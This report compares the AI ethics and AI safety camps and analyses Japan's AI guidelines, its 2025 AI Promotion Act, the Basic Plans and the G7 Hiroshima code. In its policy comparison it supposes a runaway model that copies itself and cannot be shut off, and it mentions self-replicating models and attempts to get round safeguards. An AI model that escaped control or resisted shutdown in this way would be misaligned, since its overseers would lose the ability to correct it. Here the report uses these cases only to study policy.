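# AI Policy Debate in Japan and South Korea, and the Weak Rivalry Between AI Ethics and AI Safety

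## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, and how to tell whether a country has one

Japan and South Korea each have a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) and a public institute that tests advanced systems. Officials in both countries write about two kinds of worry in the same documents. One is harm that AI already does, such as hiring programs that mark down women, cameras that track people without their consent, and low pay for workers who label training data. The other is disaster, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its makers can no longer control. In the United States and Britain, people who work on the first worry have quarrelled in public with people who work on the second, sometimes bitterly. The usual view is that this quarrel barely exists in Japan and South Korea. Checking that view requires some idea of what the quarrel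 consists of and what would count as evidence that a country has it.

### Two concerns

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses, and on who is accountable for them. AI safety, in the narrow sense, is research and advocacy on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving advanced AI. The worst cases are called catastrophic risk, which is harm on a very large scale, and existential risk, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Officials in Tokyo and Seoul often use "safety" much more broadly, so a sentence about safety in a Japanese guideline may have nothing to do with catastrophe.

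AI safety and AI ethics have different roots. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far cleverer than people could escape control, and to a 2016 research agenda that turned this concern into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming the score it is trained on. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. If a program rejects women's job applications, a safety researcher will tend to ask whether its designers specified the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher will ask whose past decisions it learned from, who profits from it and where a rejected applicant can appeal.

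*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to different estimates of whether people will be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think they eventually will, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Each side's views on urgency, spending and the other side's good faith follow from its estimate. The two sides would still differ in their values if they agreed on the odds. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritize the people who already carry most of the burdens.

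### The quarrel of 2023

The tension was several years old when it reached the newspapers in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories also wanted new regulators, audits, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for technical safety research.

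The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations that they had proposed themselves, including watermarking. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for their products' output, and they wanted gig workers, artists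 and migrants to have a say. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

The two groups clashed less in their demands than in their tone. Both wanted binding rules on companies and objected to unelected technology executives making the decisions. The pause was the one large demand that the ethics researchers did not take up. The two groups fought over which harms the public should hear about.

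The dispute intensified again in May, when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics found it suspicious in itself that company heads had signed.

In Britain the dispute reached Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* reports that in the months before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of a House of Lords committee later said they thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated. They warned that such fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and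 disinformation, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

### The distraction argument

The charge running through all of this is the distraction argument: talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from people whom AI harms today. Critics have mostly made it in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument. On their reconstruction, talk of extinction has four effects:

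1. It feeds hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. It pulls legislators towards AI that does not exist yet.

Anything with these effects, the argument goes, distracts from present harm.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute every step. They think that ChatGPT caused investment to soar, and that the fear followed the investment. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. On legislation, the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias and toxic language out of a training set may do nothing about loss of control, so money spent on one problem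 doesn't fund work on the other. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper's political evidence is largely a handful of American decisions.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes two ways that attention to one field could affect a neighbouring one. If the fields share a fixed pool of attention, any gain for one is a loss for the other. If interest in one makes the whole subject look important, the pool grows and the other field gets some of the new attention. Which of these happens is an empirical question. Häggström, who places himself on the safety side, cites an early survey by Grunewald, which found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose through the rest of 2023 after that year's letters. Too much else happened that year to determine what caused the rise.

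The best test so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe but did not reliably lower their concern about present harms, which remained the larger worry throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. This is decent evidence that news about extinction risk does not distract ordinary people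 from present harms. The experiments did not test whether extinction risk diverts grants, jobs and ministers' time, which is the question that matters most to the researchers involved.

Settling the question of crowding-out would not end the dispute. If existential risk is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the ethics researcher Meredith Whittaker put it in a remark Häggström quotes, then even a small amount of money spent on it is wasted. If the risk is real, diverting some money to it may be justified.

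Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". According to Bristow and colleagues, the safety side complains that ethics researchers dismiss the risk of catastrophe without sound arguments and respond with insults, and that working only on present harms may amount to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

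### Measuring the gap

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They gathered 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and the ethics and security of AI. They kept papers with at least one term from a hand-made list of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check whether each paper belonged, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with a score of 1 was pure safety, one with a score of 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Only 609 papers were mixed. They labeled authors by the same calculation across all their papers.

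Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with a single paper. In this network of 4,564 people, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. Chains of co-authors also linked the camps less often than expected by chance. Within five steps, a safety author could be linked to an ethics author in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the camp labels at random.

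Roytburg and Miller also find that a small share of authors links the two fields, but most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. The best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the ethics and safety camps. When the ethics and safety labels are shuffled, the share is still 86.4%, so the border between the fields adds less than two percentage points. The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the detailed results give the figure for authors.

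Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% are labeled mixed, because a single keyword from the other list is enough for that label. Some of these labels are surely noise. Still, it is hard to see two opposing camps in a field where half the regular authors have touched on both subjects.

A lack of co-authorship doesn't establish hostility, since people who never write papers together may think well of each other or not think of each other at all. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the gap comes from the distraction argument and from engineers' complaint that ethics recommendations are too vague to build into a system, but they tested neither explanation. They also did not sort authors by country, so their data provide no figures for comparing Japan or South Korea with the United States.

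### More than two camps

Several writers think the picture of two camps is wrong. Bristow and colleagues treat "Ethics" and "Alignment" (their name for the safety side) as stereotypes that people use in public debate and that fit few actual researchers. People disagree about whether open models are dangerous, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, and how soon machines will do most paid work, among other questions, and their answers do not sort them into two groups. The supposed opponents also share a good deal, including support for many of the same policies and a belief that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously. Bristow and colleagues worry that people who sort themselves under the two labels find it harder to hear each other.

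Journalists have also described more than two sides. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's site Schneier on Security, adds people who care chiefly about revenue or national security. Häggström too thinks that nobody can understand the tension without considering a third party, the accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. This matters in countries whose governments talk about AI mainly as a source of growth, because an ethics campaigner's main opponent there may not be a safety campaigner.

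Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots reply, goes further and objects to the word "schism" because it implies that the two groups were once united, and they were not. The separate roots of the two fields support her. Her wider views explain why she doesn't want them to unite. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term AI has never named a coherent set of technologies and that AI is, among other things, an ideology of control. She follows Gebru and the writer Émile Torres in tying the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of movements, including longtermism, with roots in eugenics. Anyone who believes this will see much safety work as part of the problem. This conflict is deeper than a dispute over priorities, and it may not spread to places where those movements have few followers.

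The division between the two camps has shifted even in the United States, so Japan and South Korea should not be judged against the dispute as it stood in spring 2023. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute signed a joint letter on "both present harms and emerging threats", and its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 adds job losses and concentrated power to its older concerns.

### Four ways of dealing with the other side

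Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, offer a finer vocabulary than war and peace. They distinguish four modes of engagement:

- Radical confrontation: people actively try to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement: people refuse to deal with the substance of what the other side argues.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: the groups share conferences and committees, nod to each other, and go on with separate agendas.
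- Critical bridging: people state openly where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together.

They then sorted 3,555 papers, about half from each field, into these modes. A language model scored every available text from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A paper that scored high on engagement and low on combination, for example, counted as confrontation. Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. Of the rest, 72 were coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Confrontation made up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers, which fits Häggström's impression of who accuses whom.

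These small numbers are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Their count of "disengagement" is also broader than their definition. They define it as deliberate refusal but count any paper that keeps to its own subject, so the category can include both researchers who despise the other field and researchers who have never heard of it.

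Academic papers are a poor place to look for the dispute. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds it on social media, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers between researchers.

Coexistence is the mode to watch for in government documents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it can make the two agendas appear united when they are never connected. A national strategy with one paragraph on fairness and another on catastrophic risk may come from officials who have thought about how the two connect, or equally from a committee that included a paragraph for each constituency.

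### Four signs of a rivalry

A rivalry between AI ethics and AI safety is open conflict over attention, money and policy, not just a difference in subject. The American and British record provides four observable signs of such a rivalry.

1. **Separate organisations and authors.** Different institutes and people work on present harms and on catastrophe, and they seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller measured a form of this. It is weak evidence alone, since an ordinary division of labour looks the same.
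2. **Public accusations of distraction.** Named people state in an article, a hearing or a post that the other side's concern is taking attention from the real problem. The Stochastic Parrots reply is the model case.
3. **Opposed policy demands.** One group asks for something that the other rejects. A different emphasis is not enough, and by this standard the exchange of 2023 was milder than its reputation.
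4. **Competition for money or official posts.** Both groups want the same grants, committee seats or institutes. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint of ethics researchers that the safety side organised better, recruited more students and got sympathetic people into influential positions. Safety researchers dispute that they have the larger share.

Accusations of distraction are the most direct of these signs. A country has a strong form of the rivalry if the two sides make such accusations and also have opposing demands or compete for money and posts. If ethics and safety have separate organisations but show none of the other signs, they are just two specialities.

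All four signs can also be missing because one side of the dispute is absent. If a country has a dozen groups that campaign on discrimination and surveillance, and no one who campaigns on loss of control, its newspapers will carry no accusations of distraction, but this does not show how the two sides would get on. A weak rivalry requires two parties that are aware of each other and still seldom clash, each with organisations or known advocates who take part in public debate. Assessing the signs in Japan and South Korea therefore requires first counting the advocates who speak publicly about catastrophic risk. Both parties may also exist without either having much influence, because a developmental state, one whose bureaucracy steers industry towards national growth, sets the terms for both.

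None of the studies above measures any of the four signs in Japan or South Korea. The nearest Japanese work, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), is a 2022 online survey in which Ikkatai and colleagues asked people in Japan about eight themes common in AI guidelines. The themes included "safety and security", privacy and fairness, all under the heading of AI ethics. Respondents were notably anxious about AI in weapons, and their attitudes varied with age. These results describe public attitudes but don't show whether researchers and campaigners treat each other as rivals. Evidence of that has to come from who sat on the committees, what each group asked legislators for, and what the groups said about one another.

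## Japan's human-centric principles and the 2025 AI law

Two Japanese ministries and the Cabinet Office published four sets of AI guidelines between 2017 and 2022, but parliament did not pass an AI law until May 2025. Officials preferred soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that the state expects organisations to follow but does not back with legal penalties. The 2025 law largely kept this approach.

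### Four sets of guidelines

The two ministries were the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which has traditionally handled industrial policy. MIC acted first, writing draft guidelines for developers after Japan proposed common principles for AI research to the other G7 countries in April 2016. MIC and METI date the draft to July 2017. In August 2019 MIC added guidelines for organisations that use AI. NEC, the electronics company, lists dignity, equality, transparency, accountability and privacy among their themes.

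In March 2019, the Japanese government adopted the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, on which the later texts build. Its first paragraph refers to dangers to "the survival of humankind", meaning environmental damage, inequality and exhausted resources, and presents AI as the technology that will help "rescue society" from them. In a British or American AI document of 2023, the same phrase would have referred to dangers from AI itself.

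The document sets out three basic philosophies. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool, without becoming overly dependent on it or using it to control how others behave. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability means using AI to create businesses, narrow social gaps and deal with climate change. Seven principles follow:

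1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe constitutional or international human rights, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI and data science, including how data can be biased.
3. Privacy: no use of personal data, by government or anyone else, should infringe a person's freedom, dignity or equality.
4. Security: society should weigh AI's benefits against its risks, pay for research on reducing them, and avoid depending on one or a few kinds of AI.
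5. Fair competition: no dominant country or company should collect data unfairly, and wealth and influence should not pile up unfairly in a few hands.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI should not discriminate without justification by race, gender, age, religion and so on, and people should get an explanation of when and how it is in use.
7. Innovation: universities, companies and the state should work together across borders, and the government should remove rules that get in the way.

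Most of this is AI ethics. The fourth principle comes closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, but it deals with deliberate attacks and rare events that a system cannot handle. The principles are addressed mainly to the state, and developers were to write their own within a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

A 25-member council chaired by Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo drafted the text. His deputy, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratories and led a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, the main business federation. Other members included Arisa Ema, a policy researcher, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who directed an AI laboratory at the media company Dwango. Eleven members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan. The rest were mostly professors and heads of public research institutes, along with a lawyer, a doctors' representative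 and the head of a study group on technology for the elderly. No trade union, consumer body or civil liberties group had a seat.

Engineers, lawyers and social scientists debated the principles in a single council, where business held nearly half the seats. Its meetings were open to the public by default. A predecessor council had met eight times in 2018, and its minutes were detailed enough for Maruyama to analyze statistically in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*. Outsiders could comment on the draft. BSA, a software industry group, wrote that it "strongly agrees" with the three philosophies and asked for more open government data. The principles probably place little burden on BSA's members, given how readily it accepted them.

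METI then took the lead with its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles*. The January 2022 version gave companies goals for putting the principles into practice and hypothetical examples of how to do so. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, treats this as the moment when soft law became Japan's settled method. It also finds that Japan's 2022 national AI strategy mentioned governance far less often than other countries' strategies did at the time. The strategy was about research, skills and getting AI into use, and ethics was covered in separate documents.

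### One rulebook for business

ChatGPT made officials pay more attention to risk. In June 2023 a new AI Strategy Council told the two ministries to merge and update their guidelines. They released a draft for public comment on 19 January 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Japan* (2024), and the final *AI Guidelines for Business* in April.

A wider range of people took part in the drafting this time. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) describes a review committee, working groups of practising lawyers, researchers and consultants, and inquiries to about 100 experts, including people from civil society and consumer groups. This is the ministries' own account, and a consumer group that answers an inquiry has less influence than a company with a seat on the committee. Still, critics and industry were commenting on the same draft to the same officials at the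 same time, so critics who wanted to change it had more reason to suggest wording than to attack other contributors.

The current text, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), has ten principles. Seven are for each business to carry out: human-centric conduct, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three (education, fair competition and innovation) are for businesses to pursue together with society. "Safety" here has the wide official sense of avoiding damage to people's lives, bodies, minds and property and to the environment, so a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian is a safety problem.

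The guidelines give separate advice to developers, to providers who build AI into products, and to "business users" such as an employer that buys hiring software. The ministries class a job applicant as a "non-business user", along with others who may be harmed by AI they never chose to use. The guidelines protect non-business users only through their advice to businesses.

MIC and METI give three reasons for leaving this voluntary: Japan needs AI to cope with its shrinking workforce, laws lag behind the technology, and detailed rules might hold back innovation. Under what officials call agile governance, companies should repeatedly analyse the risks, set goals, build controls and check the results. The sanction is commercial, in that a company may lose business if the public finds its efforts inadequate.

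CSIS argues that soft law may work in Japan because most companies there accept such norms, but that guidelines often fail to reach smaller firms and that malicious actors ignore them. In the same report, CSIS attributes Japan's use of soft law mainly to Japanese people worrying less about advanced AI than Westerners do. That cultural claim needs to be tested separately.

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and revised them in November 2024 and March 2025 (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025), and again on 31 March 2026. The 2026 version adds AI agents, which it defines as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously towards a goal, and "physical AI", such as robots that carry out a task without human intervention. The ministries also reorganised and expanded their comments on risk, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026). The main text applies the same ten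 principles to agents, with no separate rules, and includes a reminder that the roles of developer, provider and user can shift as AI products become more complicated.

### The stricter law that Japan did not pass

For a few months in 2024 Japan seemed about to regulate the most powerful models. In February the AI project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published an outline of a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. In May a white paper from the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended regulating large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products are built on.

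According to CSIS, the party was motivated less by fear of those models than by concern that the world would criticise Japan for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere. Japan also wanted rules that would fit with the AI Act the European Union was finishing and the executive order on AI the Biden administration had issued.

By February 2025 the idea was dead. That month a government study group published an interim report that relied on existing laws for each sector and on voluntary action by companies. It proposed a new headquarters to steer policy and collect information about serious incidents, without legal sanctions. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka gives several reasons for the change:

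- Other governments were retreating. Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, and European leaders worried that their own rules had gone too far.
- The LDP lost its majority in the election of October 2024, and an ambitious bill would have had a hard time in a divided parliament.
- Nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models reliably. The study group also thought that any future regulation should follow the actual risk and not the size of the model.

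The first reason fits the motive best, because an outline meant to keep Japan in step with Washington and Brussels lost much of its purpose when they changed direction. But Habuka notes that the study group had already drafted its report and put it out for comment before the Chinese model DeepSeek caused a stir in January 2025. Trump's repeal, also in January, probably came too late to shape the draft, although he had promised it in his campaign. The election in Japan and the difficulty of testing models both predated the draft.

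Ethics and safety advocates might have fought over a bill aimed only at advanced models. Neither CSIS report mentions anyone who opposed the outline because it would draw attention away from present harms. Both reports are about government strategy, so they might have missed a quarrel among campaigners, but only a quiet one. The study group also gave campaigners little to respond to while it worked. CSIS criticises its discussions as closed and asks for an open process with many kinds of participant, which the ministries claim to have used for their guidelines.

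### What the Act lets the government do

The Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act, passed parliament on 28 May 2025 and was fully in force by September. It is a "basic law", a Japanese type of statute that sets directions for policy and assigns tasks to public bodies. Most of it is about promoting AI, including research, data centres, training and international competitiveness. Article 8 also asks citizens to take an interest in AI and to cooperate with the government's measures.

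The Act gives the government four tools for dealing with harm, and the last of them is uncertain.

- Guidelines: Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The new AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and in which every minister sits, adopted a set in December 2025.
- Investigation: under Article 16 the government collects information and analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. The headquarters may ask companies for help, but nothing in the Act lets officials search an office or seize records.
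- Guidance: the same article has the government give companies guidance and advice on the basis of what it finds, or take "other necessary measures".
- Disclosure: Japanese news outlets reported that the government would probably be able to name companies in serious cases, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The Act has no express clause on naming. If the power exists, it has to come out of the general wording of Article 16.

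The law has no penalties. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but the strength of this duty is open to argument. The official translation uses "must cooperate", while Future of Privacy Forum reads it as a duty to make reasonable efforts. The difference matters little in court without a fine or an order behind the duty, but it may matter more in dealings with ministries, because a company that expects to work with the same officials for years has reasons to take their advice. Future of Privacy Forum thinks that the threat to a company's reputation could be a powerful deterrent in Japan. That is plausible, though such a threat works best on large, well-known firms.

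While the bill was being prepared, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told parliament that the government would start with guidance and take stronger measures if guidance failed. The Act does not specify those measures.

### The Basic Plan and its revision

The Act also requires a national plan, and the cabinet approved the first, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It says that Japan uses AI too little and invests less in it than some smaller economies do. It sorts risks into technical ones such as false outputs, social ones such as "discrimination and bias", crime and disinformation, and threats to national security such as cyber attacks. The government is to address these risks partly to "dispel public anxiety" so that people will try AI. The government also promised to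 double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, the public body that tests advanced systems.

The revision came less than seven months later. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), dated 14 July, is largely a response to AI agents, which it describes as capable of running entire operations in industry, government and even national security. Growth is still the main subject, now with an emphasis on robots and industry-specific AI, but the passages on risk are more urgent. Officials write that risks have become "considerably more complex and serious", and they list unclear responsibility, effects on jobs, large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and cyber attacks that agents plan and carry out alone.

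Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute is to evaluate frontier AI, the most capable general models, to help prevent events that threaten national security. Officials will promote technical standards that build control functions into models. The police are to prepare for terrorists who use AI, including in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. The government will also keep the AI Promotion Act under review and reconsider the 2019 principles for a society that takes AI for granted. So the stricter approach of 2024 could return, although the plan includes no commitment to make developers notify anyone.

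On privacy, by contrast, Japan moved to loosen the law. The first plan had called for a bill to relax the consent rules for personal data, and parliament had passed it by July, though officials still had to write the detailed regulations. Once the new rules apply, companies will be able to share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. Breaking these conditions will carry penalties, so Japanese lawmakers are evidently willing to attach penalties to AI rules that are specific enough.

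Both plans use "Trustworthy AI" repeatedly without defining it. The first plan uses it to mean a set of qualities, starting with transparency, fairness and safety. It also treats trustworthiness as a national brand, saying that Japan will recreate in AI the trustworthiness the world admires it for and sell the result as its "competitive edge". The second plan adds independence, meaning that Japan should be able to choose and run trustworthy AI without relying too much on any one country or company. An ethics campaigner, a safety researcher, an exporter and a defence official can each support trustworthy AI in one of these senses. This helps explain why they can all support the same document, and why their support is poor evidence that they agree with each other.

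### Two risks, followed through the documents

Japan's documents treat two hypothetical cases very differently. In the first, a company screens job applicants with an AI assistant that marks women down. In the second, a developer loses control of an advanced model, which starts copying itself to other computers and can't be shut off.

The 2019 principles plainly cover the hiring system, since they rule out unjustified discrimination by gender and call for an explanation of when AI is in use. They barely address the runaway model. They call for people to decide for themselves how to use AI and for society to support research on its risks, but these provisions were meant for over-reliance and attacks, not a system that resists its operators. The principles impose no enforceable duty in either case.

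The business guidelines are much more exact about hiring. MIC and METI ask the developer to train the system on representative data and check it for unfair bias, and they ask the provider to keep monitoring its inputs and outputs. They ask the employer to tell applicants that it uses AI to evaluate them, to have a person make the judgment while allowing for people's tendency to defer to machines, and to explain the result to any applicant who asks. This is a good procedure, but the guidelines aren't binding, so the employer may ignore it.

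The guidelines address loss of control over AI in two places. Under the safety principle, every business should make sure that humans can control AI "as necessary", and developers should limit risks such as "loss of control of a linked robot". This wording suits factory robots better than a model spreading across the internet. The other place is the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the ministries reprint in full and "encourage" developers to refer to. The risks it lists for testing before release include models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as biological weapons and harmful bias.

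The ministries' list of example risks shows that they had AI ethics more in mind than AI safety. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists 21 risks. Three concern biased or discriminatory results and none concerns loss of control, though the ministries warn that the list is incomplete. The outline also gives an AI recruitment assistant that interviews and evaluates candidates as an example of AI's benefits.

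The AI Promotion Act does not name biased hiring or runaway models as risks. Article 3 mentions crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to citizens' rights and interests. Biased hiring fits the last category, so the government could study a case and advise the employer. The Act gives the rejected applicant no right to complain or claim damages, so the applicant would have to rely on older laws. A runaway model might count as AI developed by "inappropriate methods", which the government could also study, presumably after the incident. The developer has no duty to tell anyone that the model exists, although the LDP's outline would have imposed one.

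The first version of the Basic Plan mentions discrimination and bias but not loss of control. The second drops the words "discrimination" and "bias" and covers chains of malfunctions, autonomous cyber attacks, control functions and tests of frontier models. These topics are close to loss of control, but the plan doesn't describe a runaway model. Developers still don't have to submit a model for testing. An applicant might still benefit from the public advice service that Japan's Cabinet Office wants to expand for people harmed by AI, and from the complaint systems it wants companies to set up. But the plan's explicit mention of fairness is about the government's own use of AI.

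The cabinet's plan is weak evidence for the distraction argument. It added advanced AI and dropped discrimination, which roughly fits the argument, but the ministries had listed bias three times only a few months before, and the new material covers cyber attacks, jobs and national security, with no mention of human extinction. Japanese ethics campaigners who wanted discrimination back in the plan would have to raise this with officials who care about growth and defence. Safety campaigners would have to go to the same officials, because they got tests of frontier models but no requirement that developers take part.

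## The Hiroshima Process and Japan's AI Safety Institute

In 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, talks among the member countries produced the code for developers of advanced AI that MIC and METI reprint in their business guidelines. A few months later, Japan opened its AI Safety Institute (AISI). In both projects, Japanese officials took severe risk more seriously than before, but nearly always listed it with bias, privacy and disinformation.

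### From a summit to a code

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, two months after the open letter that called for a pause in AI training. They wanted common expectations for generative AI and asked their digital and technology ministers to negotiate them through the Hiroshima AI Process. By October the ministers had produced two documents for organisations that develop advanced AI, a set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct. The leaders welcomed both and promised to update them as the technology changed (G7, 2023).

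On 1 December the ministers endorsed a wider package that included the code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) calls it the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders agreed on. The package extended the eleven guiding principles to everyone who designs, provides or uses advanced AI. According to Japan AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it also added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks such as disinformation.

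The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary, and each country may apply it in its own way. The table below sorts its eleven actions by type of risk, using the examples the G7 ministers gave. It counts weapons, major cyber attacks, loss of control and large accidents as severe risks, and bias, privacy violations, deception and similar problems as present harms. The ministers did not divide the actions this way themselves, and some are hard to classify.

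| Action | Risk addressed | Examples in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for risks and reduce them | Both | Biological weapons, self-replicating models, bias, disinformation |
| 2. Look for flaws and misuse after release | Both | Incident records, rewards for reporting flaws |
| 3. Publish what systems can and cannot do | Both | Results of safety tests, effects on fairness and privacy |
| 4. Share information about incidents | Mostly severe | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards |
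| 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | Both | Staff training, privacy policies |
| 6. Keep models secure | Mostly severe | Theft of a trained model, insider threats |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Present | Watermarks, notices to users |
| 8. Fund research on reducing risks | Mostly present | Human rights, children, bias, disinformation |
| 9. Build AI for the world's big problems | Neither | Climate, health, education |
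| 10. Develop technical standards | Both | Testing methods, cyber security, watermarks |
| 11. Protect data and limit bias in it | Present | Personal data, copyright, training data |

Five of the eleven actions cover both kinds of risk. The clearest example is the first, which lists seven risks to test for and places bias and privacy between self-replicating models and an event that sets off a chain reaction across "an entire city". The eighth action is about research to advance "AI safety, security, and trust", but every research priority the ministers name there concerns a present harm. The G7 was already using "safety" in the wide sense in 2023, before Japan set up its AI Safety Institute.

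The seventh action was watermarking, which both the signatories of the pause letter and their critics had asked for that spring. The G7 did not meet either group's larger demand. It told developers not to build systems that pose "substantial risks", but set no level of danger at which they should stop. It also did not ask them to publish their training data, which the critics had wanted the law to require.

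### What companies report

In March 2024 the G7 ministers turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for a way to find out whether anyone was following the voluntary code. The OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, had published its own AI principles in 2019. It tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to companies in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions in seven sections. They cover how an organisation finds and manages risks, how it secures its systems, what it publishes, who is responsible internally, how it labels AI content, what safety research it funds and what it does for the public good. Companies may write as much or as little as they like, and the first reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

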